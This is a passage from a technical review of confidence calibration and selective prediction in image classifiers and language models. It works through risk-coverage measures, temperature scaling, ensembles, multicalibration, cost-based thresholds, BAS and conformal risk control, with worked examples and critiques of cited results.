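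**Ties.** The last two rows of the table differ because isotonic regression and histogram binning give several answers the same confidence. AURC in these rows is the average over all orders of the tied answers. Isotonic regression raises signal B's AUROC because the two pairs in the wrong order become ties, which count half. It can't lower AUROC on the grades used for fitting, but on new answers it may turn a correctly ordered pair into a tie. Histogram binning can harm the ranking more. Here it turns signal B into signal A, so ECE falls to zero and the ranking disappears. It can even reverse the order of two bins if the answers in the higher bin happened to be right less often.

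Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective prediction because it gives answers tied scores, and the system then has to choose among them more or less at random. They cite *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* for the finding that histogram binning and vector scaling, which adjusts each class's raw score separately, consistently lowered AUROC. An earlier version of their analysis, in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), recommended vector scaling and a form of binning to improve the ranking.

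**Temperature scaling.** Dividing all the raw scores by T never changes which option comes first, but it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. The confidence of the top option is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−d/T))

where d is the top option's lead over another option, and the sum covers all the other options. With two options there is only one lead, and a bigger lead means higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more, the order can change.

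Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two questions with three options each. In the first question, the top option's logit is 1 higher than both of the others. In the second, it is 0.1 higher than one and 3 higher than the other. At temperature T = 1, the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system would accept the first answer before the second. At T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so it would accept the second before the first. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of both other options in the first question much closer to the top option's, but in the second question the closest option was already almost level.

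They argue that such swaps are extremely rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, because the order stays reversed after the crossing. In their example, the crossing is at about T = 1.72, and the second answer ranks first at every higher temperature. Their experiments are better evidence that the reordering makes little difference in practice.

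### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare a system with one that gives the same answers but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, to find out what limits selective prediction. If the system's overall accuracy is a, the perfect ranking has an accuracy of 1 up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. The selective classification gap at coverage c is the perfect ranking's accuracy minus the system's.

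At 50% coverage, the perfect ranking is 100% accurate and signal B is 80% accurate, so the gap is 0.20. The gap is 0.17 at 60% coverage and zero at every other level, because signal B's only ranking error is placing answer 5 above answers 6 and 7. Signal B's E-AURC is the average gap over all ten levels, which is 0.037.

The paper's main theoretical result is that five terms together put an upper limit on the gap:

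- Noise: some questions have no predictable answer, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong.
- Approximation error: the model is less accurate than the best possible classifier on the questions it answers.
- Ranking error: the system accepts the wrong questions. This is the accuracy it would have if it accepted the questions it was most likely to get right, minus the accuracy it has with its own choice.
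- Sampling error: the test set is finite, which adds a term proportional to 1/√n for n test questions.
- Everything else, mainly imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

The paper's formula for approximation error doesn't match this description. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the absolute difference between the probability that the model is right and the probability that the answer is yes. These are equal whenever the model answers yes, so the error is zero. Suppose the answer to every question has a 30% chance of being yes and the model always says yes. At 20% coverage the gap is 0.70, but the noise term is 0.30 and the approximation and ranking terms are both zero. The terms add up to only 0.30, so the limit fails. If approximation error is instead the accuracy lost compared with the best possible classifier, it is 0.40 in this example and the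 terms add up to 0.70, which equals the gap.

With that correction the limit holds, but it is loose, because the first two terms alone add up to the error rate among the accepted answers, which is already at least as large as the gap. The five terms are therefore more useful as a list of things to investigate than as a calculation of how much each contributes. Only ranking error depends directly on how good the confidence signal is, and it stays the same under any strictly increasing adjustment of the confidence scores.

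Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, using the probability of the first answer token as confidence. On MMLU, the 12-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter version (74.5% against 59.6%) and had a lower E-AURC (0.082 against 0.107). They conclude that more capacity reduces the gap. But E-AURC falls as accuracy rises, even if confidence ranks the answers no better. Dividing each figure by the E-AURC of a random ranking at the same accuracy gives 0.37 for the larger model and 0.35 for the smaller one, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, both come to 0.35. The larger model therefore made fewer errors, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

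Difficulty had a larger effect. The smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, which the researchers identified from agreement between people and language models. The expected E-AURC of a random ranking is at most about 0.37, whatever the accuracy, so confidence was close to useless on the noisiest questions.

### Temperature scaling compared with ensembles

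Rabanser and Papernot tested four sources of confidence on three image classifiers. The first is the maximum softmax probability, and the second is the same probability after temperature scaling. The third is self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain images during training and gives the model an extra "abstain" class. The fourth is an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five networks trained from different random starting points.

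Rabanser gives these results for CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. Lower is better in every column.

| Classifier | Method | E-AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Softmax | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Softmax | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.045 |
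| | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Softmax | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.026 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed 94% of the small network's calibration error but lowered its E-AURC by only 0.001. In the other two networks, temperature scaling changed E-AURC by at most 0.001, and made it worse in one of them. The ensembles reduced E-AURC by 16% to 24%.

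An ensemble can change the order because it adds information that a single network's confidence doesn't contain. Suppose one network in an ensemble of five gives a confidence of 0.90 to its answers for two images. If the other four networks also give the first answer 0.90, its average confidence stays at 0.90. If three of them give the second answer 0.90 but the fourth gives it only 0.10, its average falls to 0.74, and the system now accepts the first answer before the second.

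Some of the ensembles' advantage may come from higher accuracy, since averaging networks also changes their answers and E-AURC depends on accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge a similar problem with training methods that affect both accuracy and ranking. The result for temperature scaling is more secure because the method leaves every answer, and therefore accuracy, unchanged.

Across all 12 rows of the table, the correlation between ECE and E-AURC is about 0.44. For ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50, the method with the lower ECE usually has the lower E-AURC too, but the temperature-scaled version of the small network has the lowest ECE in the table and nearly the highest E-AURC. An evaluator who tested only ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50 might wrongly conclude that ECE is a reasonable substitute for a measure of selective prediction.

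The researchers report the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and on StanfordCars, a set of car photographs in 196 classes. They also tested the smaller Gemma model on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but didn't reduce the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. They call the language-model work preliminary, and it covers only multiple-choice questions.

### The earlier dispute

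Before this analysis, researchers disagreed about whether calibration helps or harms selective prediction. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, concluded that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors. They tested several training methods that earlier work had found to improve calibration, including these three:

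- Mixup trains the model on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions.
- Label smoothing asks the model for slightly less than 100% probability on the correct class.
- Focal loss gives less weight to images that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence.

On CIFAR-10, none of the three improved AUROC in any of four networks:

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
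|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| DenseNet | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| ConvMixer | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Label smoothing did the most harm, nearly tripling the E-AURC of ResNet-110 from 0.0079 to 0.0226. The evidence against focal loss is weaker. ResNet-110's AUROC was only 0.0006 lower with focal loss than with ordinary training, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

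Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods often reduce overconfidence by bringing average confidence closer to accuracy. If training lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, the average can move closer to accuracy while the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap more.

Mixup raised AURC even though it reduced the error rate. The difference between AURC and E-AURC depends only on the error rate, and for ResNet-110 it implies that mixup reduced errors from about 6.3% to 5.8%. AURC still rose from 0.0099 to 0.0151 because the model's confidence ranked correct predictions above errors less reliably. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, mixup reduced the implied error rate from about 28% to 26%, and AURC rose by only 1% because the gain in accuracy almost made up for the worse ranking.

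Mixup also did better when Zhu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of right answers. ResNet-110 then accepted 41% of its errors with mixup and 45% without it, and the other three networks changed in the same direction on CIFAR-10. Mixup's disadvantage must therefore lie at stricter thresholds, among high-confidence errors, so a system that answers almost everything could still benefit from mixup.

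Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found no improvement from it.

Rabanser and Papernot reconcile these findings by pointing out that "calibration" covers methods with different effects on the ranking. Mixup and label smoothing change the model itself, so they can improve or worsen how right answers rank against wrong ones. Temperature scaling keeps the same model and can reorder answers only through differences among the options the model didn't choose. This is consistent with both the small gains that Galil and colleagues saw and the lack of any gain in other experiments. An improvement in ECE is therefore not enough to predict whether a method will improve the ranking, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

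Calibration and ranking can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues propose methods for training models toward "flat minima", settings of the weights where small changes barely affect performance. They report that these methods improve both calibration and error detection, and that they lower confidence in wrong answers while largely preserving it in right ones.

### Comparing different models

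Even a perfectly calibrated signal can have almost any AUROC above 0.5, because ECE doesn't measure how widely its confidences are spread. Suppose two answers have confidences p and q, with p the higher. If the signal is calibrated, the chance that only the first is right is p(1 − q) and the chance that only the second is right is q(1 − p). The difference is p − q. Averaging over all pairs gives an exact formula for a calibrated signal:

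AUROC = ½ + D / (4a(1 − a))

Here a is the model's accuracy and D is the average difference in confidence between two randomly chosen answers. For a model that is 60% accurate, these signals would all have an ECE of zero on unlimited data:

| Calibrated confidences | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Always 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.78 |

Calibration guarantees that the confidence signal ranks answers no worse than chance. The average confidence of the accepted answers also matches their accuracy, which helps when choosing a threshold. But a calibrated system may still have no threshold at which its accuracy is high enough.

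Comparing ECE between models is also a problem because accuracy directly affects ECE. Suppose two models always state 95% confidence, and one is right 93% of the time and the other 70%. Their ECEs are 0.02 and 0.25, but both models' confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.5. An evaluator who chose the first model for its lower ECE would in effect be choosing it for its higher accuracy.

A lower ECE at similar accuracy doesn't establish that a model is better at selective prediction either. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.4 Pro had a lower calibration error than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at nearly the same accuracy. That could be because it was less confident when it was wrong, which would help with selective prediction, or because it was less confident about everything, which wouldn't. Calculating AUROC from the same answers would distinguish between these explanations.

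A lower ECE doesn't always mean better selective prediction, even when the model and questions are the same and accuracy therefore can't explain the difference. When Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with sample agreement, stated confidence had the lower ECE but was the worse selective predictor.

### Calibration within groups

The best argument for a link between calibration and selective prediction involves a stricter kind of calibration. In the earlier example with five cardiology and five neurology questions, signal A is 0.60 for both subjects, although the model's accuracy is 80% in cardiology and 40% in neurology. If the developer recalibrates each subject separately, signal A becomes 0.80 for cardiology and 0.40 for neurology. ECE is zero before and after, but AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.71 and AURC falls from 0.40 to 0.27 (averaged over all orderings of tied answers),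 because the signal now ranks the cardiology answers first.

Recalibration helped here because it used the subject of each question, which signal A's confidence didn't reflect. Multicalibration generalises this idea by requiring confidence to match accuracy within every group in a large collection of groups, which can overlap. The groups might be defined by subject, question length or patterns in the model's hidden states. To measure multicalibration error, the evaluator gives each answer a weight between −1 and 1 according to its group, multiplies the weight by the grade minus the confidence, and averages the results. The error is the largest absolute average that any permitted set of weights can produce. With a weight of 1 for cardiology and −1 for neurology, the original signal A has an error of 0.20.

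**Predicting the model's errors.** Another way to find such failures is to train a second model, called a loss predictor, to estimate the chance that each answer is wrong. Its advantage is how much it lowers the Brier score compared with the original confidence. In the example, a loss predictor given only the subject would estimate a 20% chance of error for cardiology and 60% for neurology. This lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20, an advantage of 0.04.

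Rabanser and Papernot use a 2025 theorem by Gollakota and colleagues showing that the two approaches are closely related. For matching collections of groups and loss predictors, multicalibration error is at least half of the largest advantage and at most its square root. In the example above, the multicalibration error of 0.20 equals this upper limit, the square root of 0.04. The model's confidence is calibrated within all the corresponding groups if and only if no loss predictor can beat it.

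From this, they derive a limit on ranking error:

ranking error ≤ √(2 × advantage)

However, the proof leaves out a division by coverage, so the limit can fail when the system answers few questions. Suppose a model is always right on 1% of questions and right half the time on the rest, and it reports its overall accuracy, 0.505, as its confidence on every question. The best possible loss predictor has an advantage of about 0.0025, so the formula limits ranking error to 0.07. But at 1% coverage the ranking error is 0.495, because a perfect choice of questions would give 100% accuracy and choosing by the model's confidence gives 50.5%.

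A corrected limit on the lost accuracy is √(2 × advantage / coverage), where the advantage is the best possible loss predictor's. The system accepts the answers with the highest confidence, so a more accurate set of the same size must have equal or lower average confidence. Any accuracy the system loses must therefore come from errors in confidence on the answers that are in one set but not the other. Their share of all answers is at most twice the coverage, and dividing by coverage gives the accuracy lost per accepted answer. In the example, the corrected limit is 0.70, which is true but not very informative.

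The link is therefore real, but it is weakest for systems that answer only a small share of questions. It also depends on which groups of questions the confidence is calibrated for. Ordinary recalibration uses only the confidence itself, so it can't separate two groups that have the same confidence but different accuracy. A loss predictor that uses the question or the model's hidden states can separate them. The probes that Eusebi and colleagues trained to predict wrong answers are loss predictors of this kind, and a developer who has a good one can use it as the confidence signal.

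**Evidence from image classifiers.** Rabanser and Papernot trained loss predictors on the internal features of ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-100, the predictor's advantage over raw softmax confidence grew considerably as the classifier trained, and temperature scaling didn't prevent this. The advantage hardly grew with self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On StanfordCars, only the ensemble left little room for improvement. This fits the theory, because the methods that improved the ranking also left a smaller advantage for the loss predictor. But the researchers plot the change in advantage since the first round of training, so a flat line could also mean the advantage was large from the start.

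Checking calibration within groups can also reveal deliberate manipulation of a selective system. Rabanser describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. During training, the lender adds a penalty that makes the model's probabilities for this group almost equal across the options, with the correct option slightly ahead. The model's answers remain accurate, so an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong. But the system abstains because the model's confidence is low, and the applicants face a slow or demanding review. An auditor with test data on enough of these applicants can detect the manipulation by comparing confidence with accuracy, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies.

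### Good selective prediction without calibration

Conversely, a signal can rank answers perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. Signal B ranks answers well despite its high ECE, and subtracting 0.9 from every confidence makes its calibration even worse without changing any decision at a fixed coverage.

Image classifiers can also combine good discrimination with poor calibration. Zhu and colleagues tested a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 0.85 with ordinary training and lower with each of the five calibration methods they compared. Guo and colleagues had found that a similar network was badly calibrated on the same dataset, and that temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error.

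Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, which is a good reason to choose a signal by its ranking first. A few graded answers can be enough to fit a temperature or a two-parameter curve, which recalibrates the signal without changing its ranking. Fixing a poor ranking takes new information about each answer, such as more samples, other models or hidden states, and the developer may have to recalibrate the signal afterwards.

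## Setting the threshold for abstention

A risk-coverage curve covers every possible threshold, but a working system has to use one. An operator who knows how bad an error is compared with an abstention can calculate the threshold from that. This works only if the confidence is a probability, because the system compares it directly with the calculated threshold. Alternatively, the operator can try different thresholds on graded answers and keep the one that works best. This method uses only the order of the confidences, but the chosen threshold can't be reused for a different confidence signal.

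### Thresholds from costs

Chow's rule compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of abstaining. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs d, which is between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of being right, the system should answer when

1 − p ≤ d, or p ≥ 1 − d

With d = 0.25, a wrong answer is as bad as four abstentions, so the system should answer when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

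*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) generalizes Chow's rule to any values assigned to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Let G be the gain from giving a right answer instead of withholding it, and L the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it. The confidence threshold is L/(G + L). If a right answer saves a clerk 10 minutes, a wrong one takes 90 minutes to correct and an abstention changes nothing, the threshold is 90/100 = 0.90. Chow's rule is the case where G = d and L = 1 − d.

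Here are the costs for the ten answers with d = 0.25:

| Signal | Threshold | Answered | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75, from the rule | 10 | 4 | 4.00 |
| A | 0.75, from the rule | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| B after isotonic regression | 0.75, from the rule | 4 | 0 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.97, tuned on the grades | 4 | 0 | 1.50 |
| A perfect ranking | Tuned on the grades | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

Signal B has the better ranking but costs more than signal A under Chow's rule, because all of its confidences are above 0.75. Signal A abstains throughout, which is the best anyone can do without a way to tell the answers apart. The isotonic fit changes signal B's confidences to 1, 2/3 and 0, so only the first four answers reach 0.75. Tuning the cutoff on the raw confidences selects the same four. (Both use the ten grades that also determine the cost, so new answers would probably cost more.)

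If d rises to 0.40, recalibrating and tuning give different results. Chow's threshold falls to 0.60, and the model answers seven questions using the recalibrated signal, for a total loss of 2.2. The tuned cutoff stays at 0.97 until somebody tunes it again, so the model still answers four questions, and the total loss is now 2.4. With the same cutoff, a second model whose confidences never exceed 0.90 would not answer any questions. Calibration therefore matters when the operator fixes the threshold in advance or uses the same one for several tasks.

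The way a confidence signal ranks answers limits what any threshold can achieve. No threshold on signal B brings the loss below 1.5, because answer 5 is wrong and has higher confidence than two right answers. Recalibration can't reduce the loss to the 1.0 that a perfect ranking allows.

### Thresholds from graded examples

Many operators can't quantify the harm of an error but do have a maximum error rate in mind. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use a held-out calibration set to find the loosest threshold at which the share of errors among the answers given is no higher than a target rate. With a target of 10%, this rule would accept four of signal B's answers.

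A threshold that meets its target on a few graded answers may miss it on new ones. All four of signal B's accepted answers are right, but a system with an error rate of 53% would get four out of four right about 5% of the time.

Phillips and colleagues measure this problem with **target calibration error** (TCE). They set a threshold for each target error rate from 5% to 30%, apply it to separate test questions, and average the absolute gaps between the actual and target error rates. For example, if the targets are 5%, 10% and 20% and the actual error rates are 15%, 15% and 22%, the gaps are 10, 5 and 2 points, so the TCE is 0.057.

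One study tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two biomedical datasets, BioASQ and MedicalQA. One of its confidence signals was semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers. Many of Qwen3 4B's TriviaQA answers had zero entropy, and some of those were wrong.

Errors like these limit how far a stricter threshold can reduce the error rate. Suppose 60 of 150 answers have zero entropy and 12 of the 60 are wrong. The strictest usable threshold lets through all 60, so the error rate is 20% and tightening the threshold further can't lower it. AUROC barely reflects this limit. If half of the 150 answers are wrong and entropy perfectly ranks the 90 answers above zero, the AUROC is 0.89.

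Phillips and colleagues therefore added a probe, which uses the model's hidden state just before the answer begins to estimate the probability that the answer will be right. A logistic regression then combines this estimate with the entropy. The probe gives different scores to answers that all have zero entropy, so it can separate some of the confident errors from the right answers.

On BioASQ, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of the seven methods tested on Ministral 8B. But the methods based on entropy alone could bring the error rate below 15% only by answering very few questions. When the target error rate was strict, their actual error rate stayed well above it. The combined methods came closer to their targets.

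The combination improved both E-AURC and TCE in most of the tests, but the detailed results are mixed:

| Model and dataset | Signal | AUROC | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.752 | 0.215 |
| | Probe | 0.752 | 0.074 |
| | Both | 0.785 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.045 |
| | Probe | 0.888 | 0.063 |
| | Both | 0.910 | 0.077 |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.811 | 0.071 |
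| | Probe | 0.759 | 0.073 |
| | Both | 0.791 | 0.061 |

For Gemma, two signals with the same AUROC have very different TCEs. For Qwen, the combined signal, which was supposed to be safer, has the highest AUROC but the worst TCE. AUROC is therefore a poor guide to whether a system will meet its target, but these figures can't establish which signal is safest, because each test set had only about 150 questions. Gemma's TCE of 0.215, for example, had a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.149. If a system gives 40 answers under a strict target and its true error rate is exactly 5%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03 between the observed and true error rates.

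TCE is also an awkward measure of safety for two reasons. First, it uses absolute gaps, so a system that aims for 20% errors and makes 10% scores as badly as one that makes 30%. Second, when a system answers nothing, the researchers count its risk as the model's overall error rate. On MedicalQA, Gemma got 83% of the questions wrong, and six of the seven methods had an identical TCE of 0.657. A system that always abstains would score about the same under this convention, though such a system is unhelpful but hardly dangerous. Reporting coverage and the signed gap at each target would distinguish these cases.

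### Scoring the decisions themselves

TCE measures whether a tuned threshold achieves its target. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which instead measures the results when an operator treats the model's confidence as its probability of being right. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three times what a right answer gains. Answering is worthwhile if the probability of being right, p, is at least t, which is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t.

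The system answers whenever its confidence s is at least t. Averaging the payoff over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives each answer a score:

- Right answer: s
- Wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

A right answer given with confidence s scores 1 at every threshold up to s, so its average is s. A wrong answer's score falls quickly as confidence rises, from −0.32 at a confidence of 0.60 to −2.05 at 0.95 and −3.62 at 0.99. BAS is the mean score over all answers, and higher is better. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule.

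For the ten answers, signal A has a BAS of 0.23 and signal B has −0.13, which is worse than the zero a system would get by never answering. After isotonic regression, signal B's BAS rises to 0.49. The maximum BAS is the model's accuracy, 0.60 here, so you can't tell from BAS alone whether a model has better confidence or just more right answers.

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to state their confidence on three benchmarks. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium looked almost the same on the usual measures:

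| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

The models differ in BAS because Llama more often gave wrong answers with confidence close to 100%. These errors add little to ECE, because raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 95% to 100% widens the gap between confidence and accuracy by only 5 percentage points. Llama's BAS implies that its average error was penalized more than an error made at 99% confidence, while Mistral's was penalized about as much as one made at 93%. Errors with near-100% confidence therefore can't have been rare for Llama, although Wu and colleagues describe them as rare.

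The size of the difference also depends on where confidence is capped. An error at 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so confidence is capped at 0.9999, where an error scores −8.2. With a cap of 0.999, the same error would score −5.9. A paper that reports BAS should therefore give the cap, especially for models that often report 100% confidence.

Recalibration with isotonic regression raised Llama's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.02. A model that is right 19.4% of the time and always gives 0.194 as its confidence would also get 0.02, so recalibration stopped Llama from making heavily penalized mistakes without making its confidence noticeably more informative. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, just 50 graded answers were enough to raise BAS from −0.66 to about zero.

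BAS is closely related to log loss, and the two were highly correlated in these experiments, but they score low confidence differently. Suppose a model gets one question right and one wrong. Log loss is the same whether its confidence in both answers is 0.999 or 0.001, but BAS is −2.45 in the first case and about zero in the second, because a system with low confidence abstains.

The standard version weights all thresholds equally, including the half below 0.5, where the system would give answers that are probably wrong by its own confidence estimate. Wu and colleagues offer weighted versions for applications that need stricter thresholds. An operator who already knows how to weigh wrong answers against abstentions can skip the average and calculate the score at the one threshold that matters.

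Subramani and colleagues make that easier with a score called EURO, which rescales the payoff at a given threshold so that the worst possible decisions score 0 and the best score 1. At a threshold of 0.75, signal B scores 0.33, signal A scores 0.67 and the recalibrated signal B scores 0.89. Their costs in the first table give the same ranking.

The researchers also found a case where the better-calibrated method led to worse decisions about which outputs to trust. They averaged results over six models that had to call software tools. A kernel-regression baseline had a smooth calibration error of 0.02 and an average EURO of 0.78 across all thresholds. A probe on the models' middle layers had a higher calibration error, 0.06, but a better average EURO, 0.87.

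### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues wanted a measure of calibration that limits how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting the confidence. For any interval of confidence values, they add up the differences between grade and confidence for the answers in that interval and divide by the total number of answers. Cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute result for any interval:

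cutoff calibration error = max over intervals of |Σ (grade − confidence)| / N

Signal A's error is zero. Signal B's is 0.361, from the interval between 0.91 and 0.96, which contains all four wrong answers and only two right ones. The measure also detects the small change to signal A that smooth calibration error almost misses, where right answers get 0.599 and wrong ones get 0.601. After that change, an interval can contain one group without the other, so the error rises from 0 to 0.24.

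An operator can apply a cost-based threshold directly to the confidences or adjust the confidences first. Rossellini and colleagues prove that skipping the adjustment raises the average cost per question by at most twice the cutoff calibration error, compared with the best adjustment that never reverses the order of the confidences. With signal B and a threshold of 0.75, the total cost over ten questions is 4.0 without adjustment and 1.5 with the best adjustment. The difference is 0.25 per question, well below the limit of 0.72.

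Exact ECE gives a stronger guarantee because it also covers adjustments that reverse the order. But these include rules nobody would follow, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. No method can reliably estimate exact ECE for every signal with a continuous range of values, whereas the estimate of cutoff calibration error approaches the true value at a rate of 1/√n for any signal.

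The proven margin is wide, though. With 10,000 graded answers, it is 0.22 at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200,000 answers. The actual estimation error is probably much smaller, because the formula has to hold for every possible distribution.

The same analysis gives a reason to prefer isotonic regression to Platt scaling when graded answers are plentiful. The cutoff calibration error of isotonic regression shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, because it fits an S-shaped curve, which may not match the true relationship between confidence and accuracy even with unlimited data.

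### Calibration among the accepted answers

A user of a selective system sees only the answers it gives, so those are the answers whose confidence needs to be right. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, call a system selectively calibrated if

P(right | confidence = p, accepted) = p

at every confidence p among the accepted answers. If a signal is perfectly calibrated and the system accepts answers by comparing that same signal with a threshold, this holds automatically. It can fail if something else decides which answers to accept. For example, signal A's confidence would be 0.20 too low if the system answered only the five cardiology questions.

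Fisch and colleagues instead train a system to abstain when its confidence is likely to be wrong. In their example, a system predicts lung cancer from a scan. If a patient has a 30% risk, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but the doctor needs to know about the risk. An ordinary selective system might abstain because the outcome is uncertain, whereas a selectively calibrated one can accept the case as long as the 30% estimate is reliable. If the estimate is unreliable, the system may still give its prediction and withhold only the confidence.

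Suppose the confidence is accurate for scans from one type of machine and 0.10 too low for scans from another. Rejecting all scans from the second type removes the calibration error, even though some of the rejected predictions were very confident and correct. In practice, the unreliable inputs are not identified in advance, so the researchers train a small neural network to find them, using the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is. They train it on deliberately distorted images so that it learns to recognise conditions in which confidence is inaccurate.

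The tests used corrupted photographs and 1,337 lung scans from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. The method reduced calibration error among accepted cases, averaged over coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules such as accepting the most confident predictions. The lung results varied more because there were fewer scans. The method also depends on the training distortions resembling the data the system will receive in use, which nobody can guarantee.

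### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold from graded examples and adds a mathematical guarantee about new ones. In the simplest version, the operator sets a limit α on the probability that the next question gets a wrong answer. With n graded answers, the system uses the loosest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the new answer is an accepted error. If the new question comes from the same source as the graded ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 questions, so the probability that the system answers it wrongly is at most α. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence or a good ranking, but a poor signal leads to more abstentions. For signal B with α = 0.20, the formula allows one accepted error among the ten answers, so the system accepts seven.

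Terven and colleagues point out that conformal abstention limits errors as a share of all questions (the generalised risk), not as a share of the answers given. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong would satisfy a limit of 5%.

A stricter version limits the error rate among the answers given. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses a Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the number of errors observed. To support a limit of 10% with 95% confidence at one fixed threshold, the evaluator needs 29 accepted answers with no errors, or 100 with at most four, so Signal B's four right answers are far too few.

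Trying many thresholds weakens this guarantee, because one of them may pass by luck. Salem and colleagues try 100 thresholds and keep the loosest that passes. They correct for the number of groups but not for the number of thresholds, so their stated confidence level is probably too high. A safer procedure is to start with a strict threshold that still accepts enough answers to pass, then loosen it step by step and stop at the first failure.

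Both versions give a guarantee only for the average over all questions. Suppose half the accepted answers are to easy questions, with an error rate of 4%, and half are to hard questions, with an error rate of 16%. The overall error rate is 10%, so the system meets a 10% limit even though 16% of its accepted answers to hard questions are wrong.

Salem and colleagues' remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, with the groups arranged in a hierarchy such as subject and then difficulty. They tested it on three small open models. On ARC-Challenge, two of the models never exceeded the limit in 500 resampled trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. The same two models did worse on the harder MMLU-Pro. One setup met the limit only because it abstained from every question.

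### When the questions change

The conformal guarantee depends on new questions coming from the same source as the graded ones, so a change in the mix of questions can break it. In the example above, if hard questions grow from 50% to 80% of the accepted answers, the error rate rises from 10% to 13.6%, even though accuracy on each kind of question is unchanged. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of groups in their tests, the risk under a single conformal threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

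A threshold can fail more badly on a new dataset, because the relationship between confidence and accuracy may also change. When Terven and colleagues applied their TriviaQA calibration to NQ-Open, 64% of the accepted answers failed exact matching. Their thresholds were 0.65 and 0.85, so at most 35% would have failed if the confidences had been calibrated.

Their separately trained answer selector worked better on familiar questions. On TriviaQA, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced errors among accepted answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The researchers score decisions with a version of Chow's costs in which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns nothing, where τ is the threshold. The average score per question is

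coverage × (accuracy of accepted answers − τ)

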